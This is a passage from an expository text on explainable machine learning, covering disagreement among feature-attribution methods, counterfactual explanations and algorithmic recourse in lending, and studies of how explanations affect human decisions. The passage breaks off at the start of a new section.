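Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores couldn't be compared across methods, so they looked at which features ranked highest, their order, and whether their scores were positive or negative.

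Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients (the slopes of the model's output). On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Results were more mixed on images, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large patches, but two gradient methods had one of 0.001 on single pixels.

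These results cannot be due to sampling noise, because the team increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed. For the COMPAS data, they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of features.

Twenty-five researchers and practitioners then compared pairs of explanations and said which one they would rely on if the two conflicted. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it and one of the gradient methods in only 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%) and that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%). The second reason is worrying in a dispute, because an explanation that exposes an error in the model may well be the one that looks wrong. Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts at work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve the conflicts.

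*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these conflicts are not real disagreements, because the methods compute different quantities. The loan example supports this. At the applicant's own figures, the slopes are +1 for income, −3 for debt and +3 for years in the job, in points per unit. The Shapley values against the first reference are −10, −10 and −16, in points of the gap. Both results for years in the job are correct. The slope is positive because more years would help, and the Shapley value is negative because the applicant has fewer years than the reference person. The slopes also depend on units. If the lender counted debt in euros instead of thousands, its slope would be −0.003 and debt would rank last.

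The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and have small sampling errors before calling their results a disagreement. This is sensible, since such mismatches and sampling errors account for much of what Krishna and colleagues found. But a lender must still decide which quantity to send to an applicant, who will probably see only a bar chart.

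Another response is to seek agreement between the methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different methods produce similar explanations, and *GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of cases where they already agree. Agreement is still weak evidence of correctness. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), methods that agree can all be wrong, though strong disagreement is a warning sign.

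### Why attributions may not predict what the model will do

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether less debt would have helped. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can fail badly for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case.

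A model with one feature shows the problem. Two lenders score people on debt alone:

| Debt (thousands of euros) | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's score | 50 | 41 | 38 | 35 |
| Second lender's score | 50 | 30 | 38 | 46 |

For an applicant who owes 6,000 euros, compared with a reference debt of 2,000, the Shapley value of debt is −12 at both lenders, because the shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's score of 38 and the reference score of 50. Paying off a thousand euros would raise the score by 3 points at the first lender but lower it by 8 at the second, and the applicant can't tell from the Shapley value which lender they are dealing with.

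The theorem extends this to many features. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, there are two models that show one behaviour each but have the same attribution. A test based only on the attribution therefore cannot guarantee better results than a coin flip. Its sensitivity and specificity, the worst-case rates at which it correctly detects each behaviour, add up to at most 1.

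To see whether the worst-case result matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. In one task, the methods had to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, though not on the images. For linear models, all these methods give the right answer.

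The proposed remedy is to query the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a lower debt would help can enter a lower debt and see. Checking many features over a range takes more work. In one example, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect, with a sensitivity above 90%, whether any of ten features affects the output. The lender can easily do this, but the applicant usually has no access to the model.

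In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation rules out any classifier behaviour that was still possible once the person knew the decision. SHAP values do not if the classifier is a decision tree of unlimited depth. They depend on the average output and on cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant, and a deep enough tree can behave in any way on other cases without changing them. Anchors are also uninformative for such trees unless they have 100% precision. Both methods become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

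Real trees have limited depth, so the result does not make every SHAP chart useless. It does mean that an explanation's value depends on knowing that the model is simple, which the recipient rarely knows. Suppliers can also design a model so that its explanations mislead.

Critics and defenders draw different conclusions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that researchers should reassess the most significant published conclusions that rest on SHAP. This would be a large task, since the original paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces several negative results to the linearity property, which allows an addition to a model to change its behaviour without changing any Shapley value. The paper therefore proposes attributions without that property, but these are no longer Shapley values,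 so Shapley's uniqueness proof does not justify them.

### Repairs

Some repairs assign shares to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Grouping also helps when features interact. Measured against the first reference, the lender could report that income lowered the score by 10 points, and debt and years together lowered it by 26. These numbers are the same in every order, so the lender doesn't have to average them. But a group's share does not identify which record to check. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the share for revolving credit, such as credit cards, does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

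Other methods average over several baselines to depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that different baselines represent different ideas of what it means for a feature to be missing. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but somebody still has to decide which baselines to include.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) leaves SHAP unchanged and adds information about when its values can be trusted. In its example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and older patients have higher values. The doctor may wrongly conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. Changing the age may also change the SHAP values of other features, and in one of the paper's cases the patient's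 predicted risk falls with age while the plotted values rise.

The card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. For each patient, the program also varies the age, records the actual change in the prediction, and draws the largest and smallest changes as two lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to predict the effect of age. If they are far apart, the card displays a warning against doing so. The paper proves that SHAP values become informative when they come with a strong enough guarantee of stability near the case.

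The provider has to produce the card, since only someone with access to the model can run these tests. For the loan, a card that included people on both sides of the three-year limit would show that cutting a debt from 6,000 to 2,000 adds between 8 and 12 points. This applicant needs 12, so the lender would have to enter the corrected debt into the model to find out whether the correction adds enough.

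## Counterfactual explanations and advice on what to change

A lender can also explain a refusal by telling the applicant which different facts would have led to approval. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a person who earns £30,000 but would have approved them at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it answers the contrastive question "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" without describing the model. Wachter and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 with European data protection law in mind, and the EU's highest court has since mentioned varying a person's data as one possible way to explain a decision. According to Huang and Grote, counterfactual explanations are now the standard way in machine-learning research to help people understand automated decisions and get better ones later.

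### Searching for the nearest approval

Training keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. Their program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's features until the output reaches a target. For an applicant with features x, it looks for the features x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

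λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed features, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance between the changed features and the real ones. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

Suppose the program may change only the loan applicant's debt, and each thousand euros of change adds 0.2 to the distance. With λ at 0.01, the sum is smallest at a debt of about 3,100 euros, which gives a score of only 46.7. With λ at 0.1 the score is 49.7, and with λ at 1 it is 49.97, at a debt very close to 2,000 euros.

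The distance adds up the changes, after dividing each one by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ| / MADₙ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far past cases typically lie from the feature's median. If five past borrowers had debts of 1,000, 4,000, 6,000, 11,000 and 30,000, the median is 6,000. Their distances from it are 5,000, 2,000, 0, 5,000 and 24,000, and the median of those is 5,000. The debt of 30,000 has little effect on the MAD but would inflate a standard deviation. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which makes the explanation shorter.

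The applicant doesn't need to see inside the model, because the explanation mentions only facts about the applicant. In the original version, the lender's program does use the inside of the model, because it follows the slopes of the model's output to find better values. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists other ways to search. Genetic algorithms, which keep varying the best candidates found so far, need only the model's outputs and so work for any classifier. Programs that solve logical constraints can guarantee how close their answer is to the nearest one.

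### How the scale picks the explanation

Three single changes would each have raised the loan applicant's score to 50. Which of them is nearest depends on the spreads:

| Change | Distance with spreads of 10, 5 and 4 | Distance if the spread for years is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 52 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Debt from 6 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Years in job from 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the first set of spreads, the program reports that four years in the job would have been enough. With the second, it reports that a debt of 2,000 would have been enough. In both cases, no combination of changes is nearer. The applicant and the formula are the same both times, so the results differ only because of the other people in the lender's records. If a lender's past borrowers had all spent a similar time in their jobs, the spread for years would be small and the program would rarely suggest changing that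 feature.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such a scale is somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's records and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more or to wait.

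In tests by Wachter and colleagues, the suggested changes depended on how distance was measured. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search using ordinary squared distance suggested a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. The search using the scaled distance left the grade average unchanged and suggested an exam score of 34.9.

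For the black students in these examples, the explanation also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's explanations for white students did not include race. So an explanation that leaves out race is no evidence that the model does not use it, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

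A counterfactual can be close to the original case and still describe a case that could never occur. Applied to images, the same kind of search finds invisibly small changes that make a network mislabel a picture. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that the "possible" in "closest possible world" matters at least as much as the "closest".

### From explanations to recourse

Early counterfactual programs could tell people to become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes that a person can make. Some features are immutable, such as age. Others can change in only one direction, as when someone gains a doctorate. Marital status can change, but a lender should not ask anyone to change it. Their program solves this problem:

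minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

For linear classifiers, a standard solver takes under a tenth of a second to find the easiest set of changes that would get a person approved, or to prove that no changes open to them would. The proof is valuable because a person with no such option will be refused for as long as the lender uses the model. A search that merely fails to find an option doesn't prove that none exists.

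To compare features, Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles. A cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles of the population. They used this measure to show that routine choices by developers can take recourse away:

- On records of 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained models with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. Accuracy barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The reason was a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Recording whether the person had *recently* defaulted could solve the problem.
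- On a larger set of credit records, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median cost for young adults was then 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on everyone.

All of these models were weighted sums, which are readable, so a readable model does not guarantee recourse. Developers can also aim for recourse during training. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites methods that train a classifier to equalise recourse between groups.

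Ustun and colleagues also replaced the single explanation with a list of options, called a flipset. The program finds the easiest change, rules out changing that same combination of features, and searches again. In a hypothetical list, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three or cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, among other options. Wachter and colleagues get several explanations more simply, by starting the search from different random points. In the loan example, a list could contain all three single changes and a combined one, such as a third year in the job together with an income of 43.

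Someone still has to check the suggested changes. A sample flipset for a 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The program's settings allowed it to change that feature but didn't specify that the number should only go down. Which changes are possible also varies between people, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses this question of personalised recourse.

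### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues object that a counterfactual explanation shows people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Their example is a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. One nearby counterfactual raises the salary to $100,000 and leaves savings unchanged, and another raises savings to $30,000 and leaves the salary unchanged.

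Now suppose that people in this situation save 30% of their salary. A raise then increases savings too, and the program can work out the effect in three steps:

1. Use the present facts to find what the rule doesn't explain. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of this applicant's savings came from elsewhere.
2. Set the salary to its new value, for example $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

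A raise of $10,000 is enough, whereas the ordinary counterfactual specified $25,000. In other cases the ordinary advice fails. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that moves its rice field to higher ground to improve the yield. Higher ground is also colder, so the predicted yield may not change. They prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual produces the case it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

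In the loan example, the applicant might move to a better-paid job to reach an income of 52. That would reset the years in the job to zero, and the loan would be refused again with a score of 10 + 52 + 0 − 18 = 44. Staying for a third year and getting a raise of 3,000 would work, because 10 + 43 + 9 − 12 = 50. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about changing jobs and waiting for a raise.

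Causal recourse gives better advice if the causal rules are right, but the lender has to know them. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out of their method partly because accurate ones are hard to build. Researchers have since developed versions of causal recourse for imperfect causal knowledge, and *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses uncertainty about which features affect which. A simpler precaution is to describe actions instead of figures. Writing "Earn 12,000 more without changing employer" instead of "an income of 52,000" would have prevented the mistake.

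### What the advice leaves out

An applicant who follows the advice may also change another feature that affects the score. If the lender mentions only debt, for example, the applicant might take a better-paid job to pay it off, without knowing that the score also depends on time in the job. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person cannot avoid this unless the lender says which features must stay the same. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of those features, or giving advice with a safety margin.

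Partial progress can also make things worse, and so can going too far. For example, a model might favour people with two to four years in a job but not those with five or more, so someone who waits too long is refused again. Developers can prevent both problems by requiring the score to keep improving in the recommended direction. Loans also vary in interest rate, so advice that leads to an expensive loan may be useless to an applicant who would accept only a cheap one.

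The applicant has goals besides getting the loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance. Advice to stay longer with the present employer could help this person get the loan and still be bad advice. The lender could collect data on people's health, families and plans to tailor its recommendations, but this would invade the privacy of the people whose autonomy it wants to respect.

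Giving people more options, or a tool for trying out their own figures, avoids this problem because applicants know their own circumstances. But with enough options, applicants can work out the lender's model. From the first two loan options, 12,000 euros more income or 4,000 euros less debt, the applicant can guess that a euro of debt counts three times as much as a euro of income. Ustun and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany to reconstruct the Schufa credit score from data that the public contributed. A lender that wants to protect its formula therefore has a reason to offer only one option.

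### Advice that stops working

Recourse takes time, and the lender may have a different model when the applicant returns. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that methods generally assume a fixed model and an unchanging world. Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the formula for people with under three years in the job becomes:

Score = 15 + income + 3 × years in job − 4 × debt

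If the applicant has raised their income to 52 in the meantime, the new score is 15 + 52 + 6 − 24 = 49. The lender refuses the loan again, by one point. Cutting the debt to 2 instead would have given a score of 53.

The two formulas could have been about equally accurate from the start, which would put them in the same Rashomon set. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, note that advice based on one such model may fail under another. Their method approximates the set of near-best models by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of the models' parameters, and looks for advice that works for every model inside it. For the two loan formulas alone, an income of 53 would be enough, since it gives 51 points under the old formula and 50 under the new one. They prove that the advice is valid throughout the ellipsoid, but this guarantee does not cover a model outside it, which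 the lender might well adopt after a recession. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) also looks for recourse when equally good models disagree.

Advice that requires the least effort is fragile even if the model stays the same, because it takes the applicant exactly to the threshold. A raise of 11,900 euros would leave this applicant just short of 50 points. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) shows that methods that minimise effort fail under small uncertainties in a person's features, and presents methods that allow for them. The extra reliability usually requires more effort from the applicant.

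*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that both causal and non-causal advice can also become invalid as circumstances change over time. In the simulations of *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), advice stayed reliable over time only under a small set of conditions, so it could give people false expectations.

Advice can undermine itself when many applicants follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the lender then retrains its model on the new data. The threshold may move, and people who followed the advice may be refused again. For example, if many borrowers game their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, the lender's records will soon show defaults among people with good ratios, and the next model will have a stricter threshold.

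Lenders can suffer as well. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compared the expected losses from a classifier with and without recourse, and found many plausible situations in which offering it does harm overall. This could happen in lending because minimal advice brings applicants just over the approval threshold, and approved applicants near the threshold are the most likely to default.

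A lender could promise to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period, whatever its model then predicts. Wachter and colleagues suggested a contract of this kind, or freezing the model for the individual. The lender would sometimes have to approve a loan that its new model rates as too risky. That seems fair for a few months, because following the advice takes the applicant real effort. The promise would also give the lender a reason to recommend only changes that make people better borrowers.

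### Choosing the explanation that suits the lender

Every option on the applicant's list is true, so a lender can pick the one that serves its own interests without lying. A lender that sells debt-consolidation loans could mention the debt. One that wants to delay a new application could mention the four years in the job. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender can choose which interest rate its advice leads to, and might choose the most profitable one.

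Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that recourse explanations are open to this sort of manipulation. Each explanation has perfect fidelity, so checking it against the model would not reveal the manipulation. An auditor would need to see many explanations together, along with the options that the lender left out. If the lender named debt in 95% of its letters, although time in the job usually required a smaller change on the lender's own scale, that would be good evidence of a self-serving choice.

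Other companies may also have an interest in which changes an explanation suggests. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes to pay for consumer explanations by combining them with automated advertising, and calls the idea a "double-edged sword". Under this scheme, an explanation might suggest that an applicant raise their income rather than reduce their debt because a recruitment agency had paid more than a debt adviser.

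Counterfactual programs look for whatever is easiest to change, so even a well-meant explanation may leave out a feature that lowered the applicant's score far more but that nobody can alter. Barocas and colleagues worry that people will wrongly conclude that the outcome was under their control. Someone refused largely because of a protected characteristic, such as race, could receive accurate advice about savings and never learn that they had grounds to contest the decision.

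### The case for recourse and the burden it creates

People cannot plan their lives if institutions treat them in ways they can neither predict nor influence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano based the best-known ethical defence of recourse on this idea in 2020. As Huang and Grote explain it, recourse is a fundamental good because it supports agency over time. People need society to be regular, understandable and open to correction so that they can achieve their goals without relying on luck. A loan is often a means to further goals, such as buying a car to reach a distant job, and a person who has no way to get the loan loses those too.

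Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien defend recourse with the capability approach, which judges people's situations by their real options. This sets a higher standard for advice, because telling someone to earn 12,000 euros more does not give them a real option if no employer nearby pays that much. The options must also differ in time and cost so that people can choose by their own priorities.

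The main objection to recourse is that it puts the burden of change on the wrong person. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, it assumes the refusal was correct, so a person refused by mistake has to earn an approval that was due from the start. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that advice can shift responsibility onto the applicant. If the applicant went into debt after a fire in their apartment, advice such as "reduce your debt by 4,000 euros" makes them responsible for fixing the result of a misfortune, and draws attention away from whether the lender should count such debts in the same way as others. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding rather than recourse.

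This is a strong objection to offering recourse instead of a review, but a weaker one to offering it at all. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the lender was right to refuse 180 of the 210 people it turned down. Those 180 have little to gain from contesting the decision and may have much to gain from good advice. The other 30 need a way to show that the lender was wrong.

A counterfactual explanation can sometimes help them too. Wachter and colleagues argue that it shows people which records to check, and they defend treating features as independent for this purpose, because a typing error in one field doesn't affect the others. Suppose the applicant owes 2,000 euros but the lender has recorded 6,000. An applicant told that a debt of 2,000 would have led to approval will notice the mistake immediately, but one told only that four years in the job would have been enough may wait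 two years for a loan that the lender should have granted on the first day. In the method's original form, which explanation the applicant gets depends on how widely time in the job varies among the lender's other borrowers.

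## What tests with people show about explanations

An explanation can match a model perfectly and still be useless to the person who reads it. Only a test with people can show whether it helps, and researchers rarely run one. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included one. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that described their tests in other words. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included a test of a method with users.

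Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many tests measured little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

### Three ways of testing an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three types of test. An application-grounded test gives experts the real task or part of it. For a loan classifier, loan officers would decide on applications with and without explanations. In one such test, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed patients from written case descriptions and images. Some saw only an AI model's suggested diagnosis, some saw its five most likely diagnoses, and others saw its diagnosis with the reasoning written out. Such tests give the strongest evidence,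 but experts' time is expensive.

A human-grounded test gives lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting what the model will do, or working out what would have to change for its output to change. For example, an applicant with the scorecard from earlier could be asked what score a debt of 5,000 euros would give. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a prediction task to study fidelity. Participants saw charts with highlighting that supposedly marked the part a simulated AI had relied on, and guessed how the AI would classify each chart. The highlighting was entirely correct for one group, and for the others it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55% with the part the AI had used.

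A functionally grounded test involves no people. It uses a measurable stand-in for a good explanation, such as the number of rules in a model. This is quick and cheap, but we learn little from it unless earlier tests with people have shown that the stand-in matters. Counting rules, for example, can show that one model is shorter than another, but not that applicants understand the shorter one better.

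### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Tests with people also differ in what they measure:

| Outcome | What researchers measure | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of clarity, trust or usefulness | The applicant says the letter is clear |
| Predicting the model | How close people's guesses are to the model's outputs | The applicant works out that a debt of 5,000 euros would give a score of 41 |
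| Catching errors | How often people reject or correct a wrong output | A loan officer notices that the recorded debt is out of date |
| Better decisions | How many final decisions are right | The lender turns away fewer good customers without approving more bad ones |

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that researchers have asked participants, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" A yes is a good result only if the AI deserves trust, which the answer cannot show.

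*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had an AI model write prose explanations of the charts that explanation methods produce. On a five-point scale, the prose raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their trust by about 0.26. Three of the seven texts also mentioned how well people or models had performed in the original studies, which may have affected the ratings. People who feel they understand a chart may still be unable to predict the output of the model being explained or notice its mistakes.

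### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the other three outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two models gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so almost the only difference between the groups with a model was how the team presented it.

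People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it. Most participants would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total, and its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

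The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, in which everyone estimated prices before learning about the model.

This result suggests that a loan officer reviewing a refusal should read the file and form a view before seeing the scorecard, and that the lender's software should flag unusual entries. It is not a general argument against readable models, because these participants were paid online workers judging apartments one at a time, while the doctors who found the misleading asthma pattern were experts examining a whole model.

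### Explanations that make people agree

Early studies often found that explanations improved decisions, but they tested models that were much more accurate than their users. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right about 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with AI advice and explanations. The AI alone was right about 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanations.

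Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME highlights of the words that had influenced the model gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Highlights chosen by a person were no better.

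Explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the law school questions helped people when the model was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the model's mistakes were easy to see. The two effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose a model is right about 84 cases in 100, and an explanation makes people accept 2% more of its correct recommendations and 10% more of its wrong ones. They would gain about 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6.

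The average effect on accuracy does not show who is harmed. In the earlier example, a lender refused 210 people, 30 of them wrongly. If an explanation had the same effect on the employees who review those refusals, they would uphold about four more correct refusals and overturn about three fewer wrong ones. Their accuracy would hardly change, but about three more people who should have had a loan would be denied one.

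People also liked some explanations that did not help them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the most popular kind of explanation called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group's decisions were not significantly more accurate.

### Reviews and trials from 2025 and 2026

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles. Haag measured effects as the difference between two groups' average performance, divided by the typical spread of individual results.

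| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice, compared with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice, compared with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people without help. An effect of 0.09 means the average person with explained advice does better than about 54% of people who had only the advice, where 50% would mean no effect.

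Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that left out some participants or did not explain how they formed the groups. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual explanations can do better in ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

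The same review describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction. Accuracy rose to 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction, but this last gain was not significant.

Explanations sometimes help, despite these averages. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and estimated how much people could gain by using explanations to get more information out of the text they were judging. The potential gain over the AI's prediction alone was roughly 10% for spotting deceptive texts and 15% for judging whether a text was positive. All three explanations in the deception experiment improved people's actual decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately mixed correct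 and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the others.

It is still hard to predict when an explanation will help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. A decision-maker therefore has to test its explanations on its own task, including cases the classifier gets wrong.

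Trust may also affect whether people check the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations and consult the underlying evidence less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations were fairly weak (0.26 and −0.29), and they do not show that lower trust causes checking. If it does, a letter that reassures a refused applicant could make them less likely to ask for the file.

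### What people ask for when they want to contest a decision

In most of these experiments, participants used AI advice to judge items such as reviews or scans. An applicant refused a loan has more at stake, usually has no access to the system, and may know facts that the lender does not.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked people to imagine being in that position. They interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes for short stays, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. The case was a classifier designed by the city of Amsterdam to help find illegal holiday rentals. After a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, the program would estimate the probability of an illegal rental, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate. The city had not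 put it into use by January 2024.

Each participant read a letter that appeared to come from their own city. It said that their home had been rented out illegally, warned of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The interviewers asked participants what they would contest and how. They then gave participants an information sheet about the system's purpose, data and rules, with a SHAP explanation in words listing the features that had raised their risk score, and asked what else they wanted to know.

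The participants asked for three things:

- **Help in making sense of the decision.** They wanted information that they could understand and act on, and they wanted to discuss it with civil servants and with outsiders such as legal advisers.
- **Support in contesting it.** They wanted this from the city and from other people in the same situation.
- **Clear responsibility.** They wanted to see how the administration worked behind the decision and who was accountable for it.

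A list of SHAP values meets part of the first need and neither of the others. The applicant with a score of 38 could receive an accurate attribution and still not know whom to call, what to send them, or who has the power to change the decision. Yurrita and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people may object to a system's purpose or to automation itself. Explaining a single output does not address those objections.

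### Social counsellors and a welfare-fraud system

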